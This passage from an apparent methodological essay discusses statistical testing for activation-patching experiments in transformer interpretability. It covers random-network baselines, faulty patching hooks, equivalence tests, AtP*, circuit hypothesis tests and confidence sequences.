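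The paper therefore proposes random networks as the null. The researcher runs the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value has the same form as in the max-statistic test, with random networks in place of sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value with 20 copies is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researcher can also randomise only part of the network. For Pythia-160M, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised the blocks. A probe for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variance when given the embeddings alone, and about 38% when given the output of the last random block. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something beyond what was in the embeddings.

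The paper demonstrates this test only on probes, but it would also work on a patching map. With 20 random networks, the running example would need 20 × 2,440 = 48,800 extra patched runs. The researcher would record only the largest statistic on each random map, because testing each cell separately with Bonferroni would require thousands of random networks.

### Real effects in a random network

A patching effect in a random network can be real, and no correction should remove a real effect. The network still turns prompts into logits, and a patch can change them. Copying the clean vector into position 15 after block 12 gives a recovery of exactly 1, whatever the weights are. After block 1, the vector at position 5 still holds most of the difference between the two names, so patching it should restore much of the clean output. A recovery map of a random network would therefore probably be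 bright at position 5 in the early blocks and at position 15 in the late ones, much like Nanda's map of GPT-2 small.

The effect of a patch is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it, because the researcher controls both the model and the intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this but objects to the further claim that a component with a large effect is where a mechanism operates. Several routes through a network may each be enough to produce the behaviour, and the effect of one patch doesn't determine which of them to give as the explanation.

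Its example is an OR circuit in which components A and B both copy the same input. If a researcher tests candidate circuits by switching off everything outside them and checking that the output is still right, A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

Patching settles the question here because denoising either component alone turns the output on, and a circuit containing only one of them can't explain both results. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which patches would reveal every alternative route.

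Random networks are still useful for judging which features of a map come from training. With random weights, the information would probably move to the final position gradually, whereas in Nanda's map it moves mostly around layers 7 and 8. A researcher could compare the largest one-block rise in recovery at position 15 with the largest rise in each random network.

Normalised recovery makes a random network's inconsistent effects look consistently positive, because it divides each effect by its own gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, sign included. In a random network, that gap would favour the right name in some pairs and the wrong name in others. Raw effects toward the right name would mostly average out, so a test on raw effects avoids part of the problem.

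### Faulty patches

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* shows how much a bug can distort a patching experiment. The study gave models 300 questions, each followed by either a correct or an incorrect one-word answer. It copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how much the correct answer's logit recovered.

| Model | Mean recovery, middle layers | Mean recovery, late layers |
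|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 (SD 0.97) | −0.05 (SD 0.95) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 (SD 0.97) | 0.16 (SD 0.96) |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 (SD 0.80) | 1.01 (SD 0.89) |

StableLM-2 recovered fully at every depth, including the first layer, and its recovery averaged 1.38 on one group of questions. The study attributes this to misaligned hooks, the code that reads and overwrites activations. StableLM-2 stores its blocks in a different container from the other two models, so every patch inserted a vector from near the end of the network, whichever layer it targeted. The study excludes the model until it has a corrected run.

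Neither a statistical correction nor a repeat of the experiment on new questions would have caught this error. A mean of 1.13 with a standard deviation of 0.80 over 300 questions gives a $t$ of about 24, which easily passes Bonferroni or a max-statistic test.

The near-zero effects in LLaMA-2, which the study treats as a valid null result, also look suspect. According to its methods section, the two runs differ only in their last token. All earlier positions are then identical, because attention moves information only forward. Copying the last position's vector at any layer should therefore reproduce the correct run exactly, with a recovery of 1 for every question. This holds even at the first layer, where the study argues that a patch cannot recover the answer, because the patch there replaces the wrong answer with the right one. If the code patched only the earlier positions, recovery would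 be exactly 0. A mean near 0 with a standard deviation near 1 fits neither case.

The example answers in the study's appendix are whole sentences. If the experiment used those, patching only the last position need not recover everything. Until it is known whether it did, the LLaMA-2 result is weak evidence that no single layer is responsible.

A simple safeguard is to patch a run with its own activations, which must leave the output unchanged in every cell, apart from rounding errors. This check would usually reveal a misaligned layer index, because inserting a vector from block 11 after block 3 alters the computation even when the vector comes from the same prompt. Cells whose effects are known in advance, such as the dead cells and position 15 after block 12, provide further checks.

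### Cells that fail the test

A cell can fail the test and still have a substantial effect. Suppose its true mean effect is 0.6 logits, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across pairs. With 20 pairs, a single test at the 0.05 level would detect the effect about 56% of the time. Bonferroni correction over 122 cells lowers this to about 5%. To detect the effect 80% of the time after correction, the researcher would need just over 80 pairs.

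More pairs don't help if the component is involved but patching it alone changes little. Redundant inputs and backup components can produce this result, as in the OR circuit, and so can effects that cancel. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) separates a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components. It reports a neuron in Pythia-12B whose direct effect was 12.2 times its total effect on a prompt asking for Barcelona's country. Later components cancelled most of the neuron's contribution, so its total effect greatly understates its involvement.

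Effects can also cancel across prompts. A patch that adds 2 logits in half the pairs and removes 2 in the other half has a mean effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute values of their estimates before averaging, so such components still rank high. But a researcher can't test these averages against zero, because they are positive wherever a patch has any effect. It is better to look at the spread of effects in the cell and to test different kinds of prompt separately.

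### Showing that an effect is small

To claim that a cell has no important effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as $\delta$, the smallest effect of interest, in either direction. Rejecting it shows that the effect is smaller than $\delta$. The statistic is

$$t_{\text{eq}}(c) = \frac{\delta - |\bar d(c)|}{s(c)/\sqrt{n}}$$

and with 20 pairs it must exceed 1.73 at the 0.05 level.

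Suppose $\delta$ is 0.3 logits. A cell with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 8.9, so its effect is significantly smaller than 0.3. The same cell passes the test against zero, so it has a real but negligible effect. A cell with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1.2 scores only 0.9. Its estimated effect is smaller but varies too much for the researcher to call it negligible. The researcher would need about 65 pairs with the same mean and standard deviation to do so.

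To claim that none of the 99 middle cells has an effect of 0.3 or more, a researcher must reject the null hypothesis of such an effect in every cell. Each test can use the ordinary 0.05 level because the claim requires all 99 to pass. A correction is needed if the researcher instead picks out whichever cells pass and calls those negligible, because each cell is then a separate chance of error.

Kramár and colleagues use this reasoning to bound the effects a fast search might have missed. Patching every component separately can be impractical in a large model. Chinchilla 70B, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, but it can badly underestimate some of them. Their improved version, AtP\*, is still not guaranteed to avoid this. They individually patch the components with the highest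 estimates, then use a diagnostic to bound the effects of the rest.

The diagnostic patches random subsets of components. For each component, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it, $\bar\imath_+$, with that of the subsets that don't, $\bar\imath_-$. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar\imath_+ - \bar\imath_-|}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the difference and $\theta$ is a candidate bound. The researcher takes the largest p-value among the remaining components and looks for the smallest $\theta$ at which it is still significant. At the chosen level of confidence, no remaining component has an effect larger than that $\theta$.

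The method assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, but redundancy breaks this assumption. Suppose that noising A or B alone does nothing, but noising both removes 6 logits. If each subset includes any given component independently with probability 0.1, the estimated effect of A is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 logits. This is higher than the effect of patching A alone, which is zero, and far below the pair's joint effect of 6 logits. Even a perfect bound on individual effects could miss the pair, because neither component has an effect on its own.

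### Testing a whole circuit

A researcher who has combined the significant cells or components into a proposed circuit can test the circuit as a whole. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests for this:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often, within a tolerance.
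- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any one edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge usually does. To find out what irrelevant edges do, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

Two of the six circuits tested were synthetic and known exactly, because programs had been compiled into the networks. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The remaining two, both in GPT-2 small, identify indirect objects and complete dates.

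| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Date completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can pass any of the three tests without being ideal, because the null hypothesis in each is that the circuit is ideal, and a pass means only that the data did not reject it. Using too few prompts can therefore produce a pass, whereas in the equivalence test for a single cell it can prevent one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

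Bonferroni correction makes it easier for a circuit to pass Shi and colleagues' minimality test, where a significant result means that an edge is unnecessary. They correct across the edges, so the more edges a circuit has, the stronger the evidence against each one must be.

The result of an equivalence test can mislead, whether the circuit passes or fails, if the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.001 logits lower than the model on every prompt fails such a test, while one that scores 5 logits too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest passes.

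Comparisons with random circuits give a fairer picture. The indirect-object and date circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. So the two circuits that failed every strict test are still far from arbitrary, although they contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the date circuit's edges and 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges with little loss.

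When Shi and colleagues removed parts of a model by replacing their activations with those from corrupted prompts, removing the entire model did less damage in two tasks than removing only the circuit. This counts against relying on removal alone.

### Adding prompts until the result is clear

Prompt pairs are easy to generate, so a researcher might add them in batches and stop once a result is significant. This raises the false-positive rate. Testing a cell with no effect at the 0.05 level after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 pairs gives at least one significant result about 14% of the time. Correcting for the number of cells each time doesn't account for the repeated testing.

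*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence sequences for patching experiments. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true mean. The researcher can therefore check the results after every pair and stop at any time.

A simple version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval after $n$ pairs extends on either side of the mean by

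$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to 0.05. After 20 pairs, $b_n$ is about 0.50, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1, and after 2,000 it is still 0.07.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each candidate mean $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each new score $Y_t$ will be above or below $m$:

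$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore rule out any $m$ for which the money reaches 20 units. When $m$ is wrong, consistent scores make the money grow quickly, so the intervals narrow faster.

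Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Their average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. The betting method needed 102 to 118 pairs to show that a circuit's recovery was at least 0.90. The simple method needed at least 1,875, and for the two smallest circuits 2,000 were not enough.

These guarantees apply to one circuit or cell chosen in advance. For a whole map, Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction, among other options. With 122 cells, this would raise the gambler's target from 20 units to 2,440. A researcher could then stop testing the clear cells early and spend the remaining runs on the uncertain ones.

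Asiaee clips each recovery score to between 0 and 1, which is a drawback for patching maps. A faulty patch that recovers 1.38 would look like a perfect one. Clipping also gives cells with no average effect a positive mean score, because it raises negative values to 0. If recovery were normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, similar to the spread in LLaMA-2, the clipped mean would be about 0.32. A confidence sequence would eventually exclude zero in such a cell, even with no error in the statistics.

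### The assumptions behind causal claims

Asiaee notes that the method addresses how accurately researchers estimate an effect, but not whether the proposed explanation captures the model's causal structure. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should state the assumptions that connect the estimated effect to that structure. For activation patching they list three: the components studied account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric reflects the behaviour of interest.

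One coder rated each of ten papers on four questions. The papers covered circuits, patching, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction, which matches a network's activations to the variables of a simpler causal model.

| Question | Results for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, without saying what justifies it; 8 implicitly |
| Does the main text state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section; 6 partly; 4 not at all |
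| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | 0 fully; 3 partly; 7 not at all |
| Does a validation score take the place of stated assumptions? | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

The last question is whether a paper explains why its evidence, such as a large patching effect, supports the proposed mechanism over others. Only two papers did, and both studied how methods like patching fail.

Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately and acknowledge that the counts therefore don't show how common these practices are. Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding standard, because a paper can discuss its assumptions where they matter, and six of the ten did so at least partly.

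Lin and Liu report that a larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its two coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about the main texts, where such a section would appear. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally reflect a vague coding rule or the lack of full texts.

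A more basic objection is that their standard comes from economics, where researchers often can't intervene and need assumptions even to estimate an effect. In a neural network, a researcher can set an activation and measure what happens, so a claim about the effect of a patch needs far fewer assumptions. Their recommendation is more persuasive for claims about mechanisms. A paper that reports only that patching at "gave" raises the logit difference needs to say little about dormant pathways, but one that claims the model retrieves the name there has to explain why other routes are unlikely.
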